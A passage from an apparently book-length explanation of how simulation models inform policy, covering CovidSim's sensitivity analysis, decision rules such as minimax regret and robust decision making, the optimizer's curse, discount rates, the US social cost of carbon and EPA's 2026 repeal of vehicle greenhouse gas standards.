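This analysis can take thousands of runs. *VECMAtk* (2020) describes a Covid simulation of the London borough of Brent that needed 15,121 combinations of inputs to analyse six parameters. For a slow model with eight parameters, *Gaussian Process Emulation for Exploring Complex Infectious Disease Models* calculates the sensitivity indices from an emulator. Modellers can also treat the random seed, the number that determines a run's chance events, as another input. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* does this for another epidemic model,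 in which 100 runs with identical parameters gave visibly different epidemics.

### CovidSim and Report 9

The best-known test of this kind examined CovidSim, Imperial College London's agent-based model of the pandemic. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, used the model to compare two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression would make cases fall and keep them low until a vaccine arrived. The results below assume that each case infects an average of 2.4 people at the start (R = 2.4).

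| Policy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolating cases and their households, and distancing for over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolating cases and their households, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

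The range in the last row depends on how many new intensive-care cases the government waits for before it imposes distancing and closes schools. Ferguson and his co-authors concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy at the time.

The UK government was moving from mitigation to suppression that same week and relied partly on CovidSim, but the report wasn't the only cause. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK's Covid inquiry that officials had seen earlier results from the model. At a meeting on 13 March, health service representatives had said that hospitals couldn't cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, and Ferguson believes the government had essentially made its decision by the 15th.

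Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and co-authors then examined how much CovidSim's results depended on its inputs. Medical Xpress reported the work in *Multiple simulations best for COVID-19 predictions* (2020), before it was published in 2021. The researchers counted 940 input parameters, many of which had no effect on these runs, such as the settings for vaccines that didn't yet exist. With help from the Imperial team, they picked 60 that might matter and gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, with every value in the range equally likely.

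The researchers could not run every combination of 60 parameters, so they used a method that starts with every parameter at a central value, tries changes, and uses further runs on the parameters that alter the result most. After three exploratory rounds, they varied the remaining 19 parameters together in 3,000 runs for each of two suppression scenarios. This method could miss a pair like the investor's shares and price change, because it begins by changing parameters separately.

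Three of the 19 inputs accounted for about half the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were how far distancing reduces contacts, how long it takes to start isolating cases, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The last mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic. The first two describe what people and governments do, so better laboratory data on the virus would not have determined their values.

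The researchers also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty. On average, the inputs had a standard deviation of about 20% of their mean. For predicted deaths the figure was 61% in the first scenario and 39% in the second, or about three times and twice as much. (The paper describes the larger figure as 300%, meaning a factor of three.)

Epidemics amplify small differences, so the program's sensitivity to them doesn't show that it was badly written. Infections that grow by 20% a day multiply 237-fold in 30 days, while those that grow by 22% a day multiply 390-fold, and a model that didn't reproduce that gap would be wrong.

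It does show how unreliable a single run is. In the first scenario, with an R of 2.4 and the earliest trigger for distancing, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many. In the second, with an R of 2.6 and a late trigger, deaths reached 50,000 after about 600 days with the standard settings, but in under 200 days with other plausible settings.

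Neither set of runs matched what happened. The UK's official death count passed 40,000 in early June 2020, far above the first scenario's predictions for that date. The second came closer, but its simulated epidemic also started too slowly. Varying the 19 parameters couldn't correct this, because the researchers kept R, the triggers and the start of the epidemic fixed within each scenario.

### The modellers' reply

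Edeling and his co-authors acknowledge that Report 9 never claimed to predict how many people would die in the following months. Ferguson says it was meant mainly to educate, by showing how suppression differs from mitigation, and calls its results scenarios. The philosopher Nguyen (2024) adds that an exact match would have seemed surprising even in March 2020, since the model plausibly left out factors that affected the spread.

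Ferguson concedes that the sensitivity analysis was limited. CovidSim was slow and there were only days to run it, so the team varied R and the triggers for distancing. With more time, the team would also have varied how well distancing and household quarantine worked. The effect of distancing turned out to be one of the three inputs that mattered most.

Several other inputs were wrong. R was probably closer to 2.8 or 3, and the epidemic was further advanced than the team thought. By 22 March, intensive-care admissions had already passed the latest trigger in the report. Errors in the other direction partly offset these. About 3% of infected people needed hospital treatment rather than the assumed 4.4%, and intensive-care stays were shorter than assumed.

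Ferguson's strongest defence is that the main conclusion didn't depend on such details. If about 80% of the UK population catches a virus that kills 0.9% to 1% of those infected, simple multiplication gives roughly 500,000 deaths, without CovidSim. The Imperial team later got almost the same results from a much simpler model, and a group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine got similar results from its own model.

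Large errors would also be unlikely to change the comparison with hospital capacity. In the simulations, mitigation led to at least eight times as many intensive-care patients as hospitals could take. Even if that estimate was three times too high, demand would still have been more than double the capacity. Edeling's team tested only suppression scenarios, so its results don't contradict this. The choice between the strategies could therefore stay the same despite large errors in the inputs. Those errors would make a figure like 8,700 deaths unreliable, so the report should have given it with a much wider range.

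### Who chose the distributions?

A Monte Carlo study replaces a guess at each number with a guess at its distribution. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argues that this is no improvement when the distribution is as arbitrary as the number. In earlier work, he gave three plausible distributions for future warming the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid that warming.

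Suppose one expert thinks the world will warm by either 2 °C or 4 °C, with equal chances. Another thinks there is a 90% chance of 2.67 °C and a 10% chance of 6 °C. Both distributions have a mean of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| How damage depends on warming | Expected loss, first expert | Expected loss, second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square of warming, 3.1% of output at 3 °C | 3.4% | 3.4% |
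| The same, plus a catastrophe costing another 30% above 5 °C | 3.4% | 6.4% |

The experts' disagreement has no effect in the first row because the damage curve is quadratic, like the one in DICE-2023, and the average of a squared number depends only on the number's mean and variance. The disagreement matters when the curve has a sudden jump or rises more steeply, like the one Weitzman proposed. Pindyck also complains that modellers invent the curve as well as the distributions.

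Sobol indices also depend on the distributions chosen for the inputs. If the modeller had given the town's growth a range of 1.8% to 2.2%, its index would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.18, and the council would have hired the hydrologist. An input can therefore look unimportant because the modeller was too confident about its value.

Pindyck concludes that we learn nothing from applying arbitrary probability distributions to arbitrary functions. That is fair for damage from 6 °C of warming, but many inputs aren't arbitrary. Doctors can measure how long patients stay in hospital, and Pindyck accepts that physics gives some basis for arguing about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Someone commissioning a study can ask where each distribution came from, and have the modeller rerun the study with different distributions in place of any that rest on judgement. If that changes the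 decision, the probabilities in the first study deserve little weight.

### When several models agree

Changing a model's structure can also change the result substantially. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) shows this for a simulated Covid epidemic. Replacing even mixing with a network of contacts added 8,855 deaths, and assuming that immunity fades after 180 days instead of lasting for life added 15,240. Assuming that most cases were severe instead of mild added 31,100 deaths but raised the peak infection rate less than either of the other changes. Which assumption matters most therefore depends on the result the decision maker cares about.

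Modellers can go further and combine models from different teams in a multi-model ensemble. Averaging works well if the teams make unrelated errors, because many of these cancel out. Errors that the teams share don't cancel. Suppose each model is typically 10% out. (If errors have spread σ and any two have correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).)

| Number of models | Error of the average, unrelated errors | Error of the average, correlation of 0.5 |
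|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 7.1% |

If the errors of a hundred models have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the models are no better than two with unrelated errors. Shared errors also don't show up in the spread between models. The Met Office used differences between its climate model and those of other centres to estimate how far its model might be from reality. Issues in Science and Technology notes that the Met Office described that estimate in its own report as a likely lower bound.

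According to Ferguson, epidemic models of respiratory viruses have the same basic structure and draw on the same surveys of who meets whom, and very few try to predict changes in behaviour. Yet SPI-M-O, the committee of modellers that advised the UK government, relied mainly on comparing models from different groups to validate them. This can reveal a coding error in one group's program, but not an omission common to all of them.

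In July 2021, SAGE, the UK government's scientific advisory group, considered it almost certain that Covid cases would stay extremely high after England lifted its restrictions. Within days, cases were falling sharply. In *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell use this failure to argue for a wider variety of methods. They also note that the best-resourced groups didn't always perform best.

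Combined forecasts have usually done better than the models in them, even though the models share errors. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from dozens of models. Sherratt and colleagues (2023) found that the combined forecast scored better than 83% of the models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Its case forecasts became less accurate over the four weeks they covered. Beating the other models is also a modest standard, since many models in the American comparison described earlier did worse than assuming that deaths would stay at their latest level. Hellewell (2021), writing about forecasts that included his own team's, admitted that "we did not do a very good job".

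The closest test for decisions that take effect over months comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, where several teams ran their models under the same assumptions about vaccination and other factors. Howerton and colleagues (2023) found that, while those assumptions held, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model's. The assumptions stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until a new variant arrived that the scenarios hadn't included.

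## Turning many simulated futures into a decision

A council that has run its model thousands of times still has to pick one policy. It can use any of several sensible rules, and the same results can lead to different policies depending on the rule.

### Three rules for one table

Suppose a modeller has simulated three policies in four futures and scored each outcome, for example by its net benefit in millions of pounds.

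| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 80 | 10 | −40 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| R | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

If the council is willing to say how likely each future is, it can multiply each option's score in each future by that future's probability and add up the results. With probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, P averages 71, Q 56 and R 28, so the council should choose P. If it considers the four futures equally likely, Q is best with an average of 50, against 37.5 for P and 35 for R.

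Another rule uses regret and doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the gap between a policy's score in one future and the best score any policy gets in that future. In future 4, R has the best score, 50, and P scores −40, so P's regret is 90.

| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Q | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
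| R | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

The minimax regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest worst regret, which is Q. A stricter rule, maximin, compares only each policy's worst score and also chooses Q. Cai thinks maximin is often too conservative. It would reject a policy for scoring one point lower in the worst future, even if that policy scored 100 points higher in all the others.

Before arguing about rules, the council can work out how far the probabilities would have to move to change the choice. If futures 1 and 2 stay in the ratio 5 to 3 and futures 3 and 4 are equally likely, P has a higher average than Q as long as the combined chance of futures 3 and 4 is below about 37%. (P averages 92.5 across futures 1 and 2 and −15 across futures 3 and 4, while Q averages 60 and 40. If b is the combined chance of futures 3 and 4, the overall averages are equal when 92.5(1 − b) − 15b = 60(1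 − b) + 40b, which gives b ≈ 0.37.) People who cannot agree on four probabilities may still agree that this chance is well below 37%.

### Robust decision making

From the 1990s, researchers at RAND developed Bankes's exploratory modelling into a method called robust decision making. Analysts use it to look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. They start with a proposed policy and search for futures in which it would fail. In a conventional analysis, they would first get people to agree on how likely each future is and then calculate the best policy.

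Participants first list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, the relationships between them (usually represented by a simulation model) and the measures of success. According to RAND, they then evaluate the policies across the futures, analyse where each is vulnerable and examine the trade-offs. They repeat these steps as they improve the policies.

The town's policy might be to start building the reservoir today. If the modeller varies growth and water supply as in the Monte Carlo example, the policy fails in 37% of runs because the town is short of water before the reservoir is ready.

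The next step, scenario discovery, is to find what those failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes it as a search for combinations of inputs that are strongly correlated with failure. Analysts call such a combination a "box" because it consists of a range for one or more inputs. A good box contains most of the failures and few successes, and is simple enough to explain at a council meeting.

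| Box | Share of all failures that it contains | Share of runs inside it that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Growth above 2.2% | 87% | 81% |
| Growth above 2.2% and water for fewer than 145,000 | 75% | 92% |

The smaller box is a surer sign of trouble but misses more of the failures.

The council can use either box to decide what to watch for and how to improve its plan. Suppose it starts the reservoir today and decides to ban lawn watering if growth is above 2.2%. If the ban cuts water use by 10%, the plan fails in 11% of runs instead of 37%. In some of the remaining failures, the town grows slightly too slowly to trigger the ban, so the council could try a lower trigger in the next round. In the others, the town grows so fast that the ban isn't enough.

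### A carbon tax in 1,611 futures

Robalino and Lempert used an early form of the method in 2000 to study whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy, both together and neither. The policies adapted to events. The tax rose over time but fell back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either caught on or clearly failed.

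Their agent-based model had 30 uncertain inputs. They used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations of input values that were as different as possible but all reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. By the middle of this century, emissions in these futures differed by up to a factor of ten.

The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did best in futures where clean technology spread easily or climate damage was low, and the combination did best in the rest. The combination was less risky because it was only slightly worse than the tax alone in the first group of futures and much better in the second.

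Robalino and Lempert had looked closely at only a few of the 30 inputs, so they ran another search through the rest for a plausible future that would overturn their conclusion, and found none. A search like this is worth requesting when commissioning a simulation, because it looks for evidence against the recommendation. But like any set of runs, it can't reveal a fault in the model's structure.

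### Where the probabilities hide

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists not needing input probabilities as a strength of robust decision making. The weaknesses the paper lists are that the method takes a great many runs and that "robust" has no single definition.

The claimed strength is only partly real, because counting the share of futures in which a policy fails treats them all as equally likely. The reservoir policy failed in 37% of runs when the modeller sampled growth between 1% and 3%. Sampling from 0% to 3% would have lowered that figure to 25%, and sampling from 1% to 4% would have raised it to 58%.

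*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* raises this objection about the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for limited water. Analysts who try not to favour any scenario still choose a range for each input and usually assume that the inputs vary independently. But a hot year may both reduce the water supply and increase the amount crops need. The chosen ranges and the assumption of independence could change which policy looks most robust.

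The results also depend on how success is defined. *Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios for diverse stakeholder interests* (2020) found that the robustness of the basin's water users varied significantly with how much shortage each was assumed to tolerate. Likewise, among P, Q and R, Q succeeds in all four futures if a score of 30 is acceptable, but P is the only policy that ever succeeds if the council needs at least 70.

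Managers of the Colorado River have practical reasons to accept these problems. Jenkins (2025), in *As #ColoradoRiver negotiations near a critical deadline*, reports that the river's flow has fallen by roughly 20% over the past century. Federal managers tried to get better predictions of drought and climate change, failed, and turned to a different way of handling risk. They can still use probabilities at the end by asking how likely a failure would have to be before they preferred another policy, as with the 37% for P and Q.

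### How extreme futures decide the answer

Minimax regret doesn't require counting futures, but the most extreme futures alone can determine the choice. Britain's 2015 Electricity Capacity Report used the rule to recommend how much generating capacity to secure, weighing the cost of excess capacity against the risk of blackouts. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) shows that just two of the report's 19 cases determined the answer. Regret in those two cases was equal at 47.8 gigawatts, and the report recommended 47.9 because it considered only certain amounts.

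The rule made little difference in that case. Giving the five main scenarios equal probability leads to 47.7 gigawatts, and giving all 19 cases equal probability leads to 48.0.

It could matter a lot elsewhere. Suppose a gigawatt too many costs as much as a gigawatt too few, and five futures need 44, 47, 47, 48 and 50 gigawatts. Minimax regret gives 47, the midpoint of the extremes. Adding one future that needs 54 raises the answer to 49, even if nobody thinks that future is likely.

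Adding a policy can also change the answer, even if the new policy would not be chosen itself. Suppose policy S scores 160 in future 1 and −50 in the other three. S loses to P or Q under every rule above. But it raises the best score in future 1 from 100 to 160, which raises Q's worst regret from 40 to 100 and leaves P's at 90, so the regret rule now chooses P instead of Q.

For these reasons, it helps to apply several rules and see how far they agree. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used regret to compare policies when it is unclear which climate-economy model to trust. The policy with the smallest worst regret and the one with the smallest average regret both cut emissions steeply and were similar until 2050, but then differed in when the world would start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. A government deciding what to do in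 the next decade can leave that difference for later. According to the paper, however, rules based on passing a threshold might rank the policies differently.

More caution isn't always better. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compared a rule that treats estimated probabilities as correct with rules that guard against errors in them. Neither kind was better in every case. The rule that treats the estimates as correct ranked last on worst-case performance, but the rule that ranked first was only moderately cautious, at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

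### The optimizer's curse

Every rule so far takes the scores as given. But even if each policy's score is right on average, the winner's score tends to be too high, because a policy can win either by being good or by happening to get too high a score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The optimizer's curse* and suggested that it may be one reason decision makers distrust analysts' results.

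If 100 policies are all worth exactly 50 points, and a model scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10, the top policy will score about 75 on average. The extra 25 points are luck, and this overestimate grows as the modeller tries more policies.

| Number of equally good policies | How much too high the winner's score is, on average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
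| 100 | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 32 points |
| 1,000,000 | 49 points |

The bias shrinks when some policies are truly better than others, because the policy with the highest score is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. When the true values were one standard deviation of the error apart, they picked the best option 73% of the time, and the winner's score was still about half a standard deviation too high. When the values were three standard deviations apart, they picked the best option 98% of the time and the bias almost vanished.

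Smith and Winkler's paper originally reported this figure as 0.22 instead of 0.54 because their simulation contained an error. Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed it out, and they published the right figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The bias was larger than they had first reported, and it fell more slowly as the differences between the options grew.

### Searches that find a model's mistakes

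Models also have systematic faults, and an automated search is good at finding policies that look better because of them. Suppose the town's new model checks the reservoir only on 1 January. This is harmless for most policies. But if a program searches a million policies for the cheapest one that never lets the reservoir run dry, it may choose one that empties the reservoir every August and relies on autumn rain to refill it, because the January checks would never find it empty.

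Running the model more times won't remove this kind of error. Suppose that, in the example of 100 equally good policies, the error of 10 combines a chance error of 8 with a fault of 6 that differs from policy to policy (8² + 6² = 10²). With 100 runs of each policy, the chance error falls to 0.8 and the winner's advantage falls from 25 points to 15. It stays at about 15 however many more runs the modeller adds.

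A model that stands in for human judges can have such faults. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) searches a very large number of combinations of AI policies. A language model writes stories about harms from AI, then rewrites each story as if a set of policies were in force. In earlier work, members of the public scored the stories. The new study instead uses a model aligned to the public's scores, so that it can cover far more policies, and measures how much each set reduces the harm.

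This makes possible a search that no panel of people could carry out. It also allows a set of policies to win because it leads the language model to write a milder story, whether or not the policies would prevent any harm. The public could score the stories for the few winning combinations, which would at least show whether the stand-in had judged those stories as people do.

### Correcting the winner's score

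Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to move each score towards the average before comparing policies. The less reliable the score, the further it moves:

adjusted score = average + k × (score − average)

k = (spread of true values)² / ((spread of true values)² + (size of error)²)

Suppose the policies average 50 points, their true values have a spread of 5 and the scores have an error of 10. Then k is 25/125, or 0.2, and a winning score of 75 becomes 55. If the council needs 60 points to justify the cost, it should turn the policy down.

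The adjustment can also change which policy ranks first. Another policy might have scored only 62, but in a more careful simulation with an error of 5. Its k is 0.5, so its adjusted score is 56, which now puts it first.

We can estimate the unknown spread of the true values from the scores. If the scores have a spread of about 11.2 and the error has a spread of 10, the true values have a spread of about 5, because 11.2² − 10² is roughly 5². Statisticians call the full version of this method hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that another article used the same approach a year after Smith and Winkler.

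The formula works only if the modeller estimates the size of the error realistically. A modeller who counts only the chance variation between runs will correct too little, and no one would have allowed for the January fault unless they suspected it.

For faults like that, it is better to test the winner in a second model built by other people. If the second model's errors are unrelated to the first's, its score for the winner will be right on average. If the two models' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, a winner that scored 25 points too high in the first model will still score about 12 points too high in the second. The council also has to avoid choosing again, because if it retests ten equally good policies and picks the one with the best new score, the bias will again be 15 points.

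The council can also adopt the policy in stages. It might ban lawn watering in two districts for a summer, after deciding how much water the ban must save to be worth extending. A reservoir is harder to try out, but the council can pay for the design and the land now and decide in three years, when it knows more about growth, whether to build. Waiting is risky too, because the town may run short of water in 14 years and the delay would use up three of them.

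### Google DeepMind's 24 interventions

*Economic Policy for AGI*, a recent paper from Google DeepMind, applies several of these ideas to the much larger problem of what governments should do if artificial general intelligence (AGI) displaces large numbers of workers. It assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax interventions using what it calls "an automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". The futures it considers range from mild disruption to a theoretical economy without human labour.

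The paper recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people who earn less than a set amount receive money from the tax authority instead of paying tax. With a threshold of £20,000 and a rate of 50%, for example, someone who earns £12,000 would receive £4,000.

Calculating regret requires a score for every intervention in every future. Past recessions offer some evidence about mild disruption, but no economy has ever run without human labour, so the scores for that future rest on assumptions. This matters most if "least regret" means minimax regret, because the future with the least evidence could then determine the ranking, as the two extreme cases did for Britain's electricity.

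The optimizer's curse also applies here. If all 24 interventions were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would look nearly 20 points better than it is. Using several agents may not reduce this error much if they run on the same language model and share its mistakes.

Jacobs and Imas (2026), two Google DeepMind economists, evaluate 11 policies in an essay with the same title. They consider each policy's effect on people's agency and welfare, how feasible it is, and how well it lasts across scenarios. Using several measures helps because a policy that scores well on welfare may be impossible to administer. But a winning policy still needs an independent retest, and this essay doesn't provide one because it comes from the same organisation.

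The phasing is the easiest part of the recommendation to defend. American researchers tested negative income taxes in randomised experiments in the late 1960s and 1970s, so governments have some evidence of how people respond to the payments. Those experiments can't show how to fund the payments once few people earn a taxable wage. A government could start with a small scheme and announce in advance what would lead it to expand, such as a specified fall in the share of adults with jobs.

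## How the choice of inputs can produce a wanted answer

A council can get the answer somebody wanted even with a well-tested model and a sensible decision rule, because people choose the inputs. Suppose the town's reservoir costs £100 million today, takes 15 years to build, and then supplies water worth £6 million a year. A consultant adds up the benefits until year 60, reducing them by 2% for every year the town has to wait. They total £131 million in today's money, for a net gain of £31 million. Each change in the table is easy to defend and turns that gain into a loss.

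| What the consultant chooses | Change | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter value | Reduce benefits by 4% a year instead of 2% | −£31 million |
| Time horizon | Stop counting at year 40 | −£13 million |
| Baseline | Assume the town would fix its leaking pipes anyway, so the reservoir adds only £4 million a year | −£12 million |
| What counts as a cost | Include £40 million for the farmland it floods | −£9 million |

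After simulating both a wet and a dry climate, the consultant can show the council only the dry one, in which the reservoir looks most useful. The consultant can also stop adjusting the model as soon as the reservoir looks worthwhile. The model's structure involves further choices, as the argument over technical progress in World3 showed.

Eight choices with two reasonable options each give 2⁸, or 256, versions of the study. If only one version in twenty favoured the reservoir, its supporters would still have about a dozen to pick from, and they could defend every input in the one they published. The reservoir's estimated gain in that version would probably also be too high, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse.

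### Deliberate choice, wishful judgement and habit

Someone who runs all 256 versions and publishes the most convenient one is choosing the answer deliberately. This is probably less common than motivated judgement, in which an honest person checks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

Suppose each study contains a coding error that is equally likely to make the reservoir look £20 million better or £20 million worse than it is. An engineer who believes in the reservoir rechecks the code after every disappointing result, finds the error and fixes it, but sees no reason to recheck a good result. Half of the engineer's studies end up correct and half overstate the reservoir's value by £20 million, so on average they overstate it by £10 million, even though every correction was genuine and the engineer did not deliberately manipulate the results.

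Habit can have the same effect, even when nobody wants a particular answer. A modeller may use 3% because the last study did, or stop at 2055 because the spreadsheet ends there. The published number looks the same whatever the modeller's reason for choosing the inputs. To work out the reason, a reader needs to know what else the modeller tried and when, which most reports leave out.

### A thousand dollars in a hundred years

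Economists call the consultant's yearly reduction discounting, and the percentage is the discount rate. The usual argument for it is that money can earn a return. If $52 invested at 3% a year grows to $1,000 in 100 years, it makes little sense to spend more than $52 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now. (At rate r, an amount A due in t years is worth A / (1 + r)^t today.)

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
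|---|---|
| 1% | $370 |
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 5% | $7.60 |
| 7% | $1.15 |

The highest value is more than 300 times the lowest. For damage five years away, the same range of rates gives values from $713 to $951, so the choice of rate matters far less. Climate policy is especially sensitive to the rate because most of its costs come early and most of its benefits decades later.

Many climate-economy models build the rate from three numbers:

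discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to a generation that is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The rate of time preference, δ, reduces the weight given to future people's welfare only because they live later.

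*Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) compares the values of δ and η in two famous studies. Nordhaus tried to match what investors earn in financial markets and used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2. The Stern Review argued on ethical grounds for a δ close to zero and used an η of 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 5.5% for Nordhaus and about 2% for Stern. The $1,000 of damage is then worth about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's.

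### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost, and the official figure has changed with almost every president.

The George W. Bush administration initially assigned no dollar value to cutting carbon emissions in its fuel-economy rules for light trucks. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly for that reason. The Obama administration then set up a working group from several agencies, which ran DICE and two other models to produce a common figure. The amounts in the table are in dollars of different years, so small differences between them mean little.

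| Administration | Whose damage counts | Main discount rate | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | Everyone's | 3% | $21 |
| Obama, 2013 | Everyone's | 3% | $33 |
| Trump, first term | Damage in the US only | 3% and 7% | About $7 and $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | Everyone's | 3% | $51 |
| Biden, 2023 | Everyone's | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, second term | Usually nobody's | None | Usually no value |

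The Obama group never claimed that 3% was correct. According to Pindyck, it was a middling figure that all the members could live with.

Most of the fall in the social cost of carbon under the first Trump administration came from counting only damage inside the United States. At a discount rate of 3%, this cut the estimate to about a seventh of what it had been. Supporters argued that Americans pay for the rules, so the rules should be judged by their benefits to Americans. Opponents replied that if every country ignored the harm it does to others, all of them would cut emissions too little. More climate research can't settle this, because both sides could agree on the damage in every country and still disagree about which countries to count.

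The figure rose to $190 in 2023 for two reasons. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used newer estimates of warming and damage, and it lowered the discount rate, partly because interest rates had fallen over the previous decades. Both of the Biden administration's estimates included results at a 2.5% discount rate, so we can separate the two effects. At that rate, the newer estimates of warming and damage raised the figure from $76 to $120. Lowering the rate to 2% then raised it to $190.

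In 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the working group, as the first had done, and withdrew its figures. The White House told agencies in guidance to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where the law requires it. Leaving emissions out of a total of costs and benefits has the same effect as valuing them at $0.

### Pindyck's charge and the replies

Pindyck argues that these models are close to useless for setting policy, because modellers have so much freedom that they can produce "almost any result one desires". Changing the discount rate is probably enough to move the estimate from a few dollars a tonne to several hundred. Nordhaus got $11 in one study, while the Stern Review's policies implied more than $200. Pindyck says that if the two had swapped assumptions, each would have got roughly the other's result. On this view, anyone who has chosen a discount rate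 already has most of the answer, and running it through a large program makes a personal opinion look like a scientific finding.

Pindyck expects the economists John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock to find this too harsh, and he sets out the case for using the models. All models simplify, and economists use them all the time. The climate and the economy affect each other in so many ways that it is hard to think about them without a model. A government that regulates emissions needs an estimate of the harm they do. If it asks experts instead, they will still be using unwritten models, as Epstein argued. Weyant, Metcalf and Stock believe the models can help governments design and compare policies if used properly.

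Pindyck thinks a bad model can be worse than none because its users often aren't honest about its limits. He would ask experts how likely a climate catastrophe is and how far emissions must fall to prevent it, then do a simple calculation. In his example, the experts give a 20% chance that output will be 10% lower in 50 years, a 10% chance that it will be 30% lower and a 5% chance that it will be 50% lower. The expected loss is 7.5% of output in that year:

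0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5%

This is much easier to follow than DICE, but it doesn't solve the problem Pindyck complains about. He accepts that his result would still depend on the discount rate, and the present value of that loss is seven times as large at a rate of 1% as at 5%. The experts' probabilities would also be as open to wishful judgement as any model's inputs.

Pindyck is right that a climate model can't determine which discount rate a government should use. But Nordhaus and Stern both wrote down their inputs, so other people could change them and find that the discount rate explains most of the gap between their estimates. If the two had given only their figures, $11 and $200, we would have had to guess why they differed. The freedom to choose inputs that Pindyck describes does the most harm when readers see a single figure and don't know how much a different rate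 would change it.

### The repeal of American vehicle standards

In February 2026, EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars, vans and lorries. It also rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding on which the standards depended, its formal decision that these gases threaten public health and welfare. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces savings of more than $1.3 trillion from 2027 to 2055 but lists no offsetting costs.

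The costs are in the agency's impact analysis, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). It simulates vehicle sales and use with and without the standards. Without them, vehicles are cheaper to make and the country needs fewer electric vehicle chargers, but drivers spend more on fuel and repairs. EPA ran four scenarios, combining two assumptions about fuel prices with two ways of counting fuel costs. All amounts are in billions of 2024 dollars.

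| Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Savings at 3% | Costs at 3% | Net gain at 3% | Net gain at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Vehicle's lifetime | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 | 89 |
| Low | Vehicle's lifetime | 1,340 | 1,090 | 250 | 320 |
| Reference | First 2.5 years | 1,290 | 500 | 790 | 600 |
| Low | First 2.5 years | 1,340 | 420 | 920 | 680 |

The savings hardly differ between scenarios, so the results differ almost entirely because of how EPA treats fuel. The discount rate can also change whether repeal looks like a loss or a gain. In the first scenario, repeal has a net cost to the country of $180 billion at a 3% rate but a net benefit of $89 billion at 7%. Buyers save on the vehicle when they buy it but pay for the extra fuel over many years, so a higher rate shrinks the costs more than the savings.

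**Fuel prices.** The reference prices are forecasts from the US Energy Information Administration, based on oil at $91 a barrel. The low-price scenarios use the agency's case with oil at $47. EPA says that fuel prices 10 or 15 years ahead are very uncertain, and that the reference prices leave out the effect of President Trump's policies to lower them. That is a fair reason to test a low price, but the uncertainty is also a reason to test a high one, and none of the four scenarios includes one. The lower price improved the result by $430 billion. If an equally large price rise worsened it by the same amount, repeal would cost about $610 billion.

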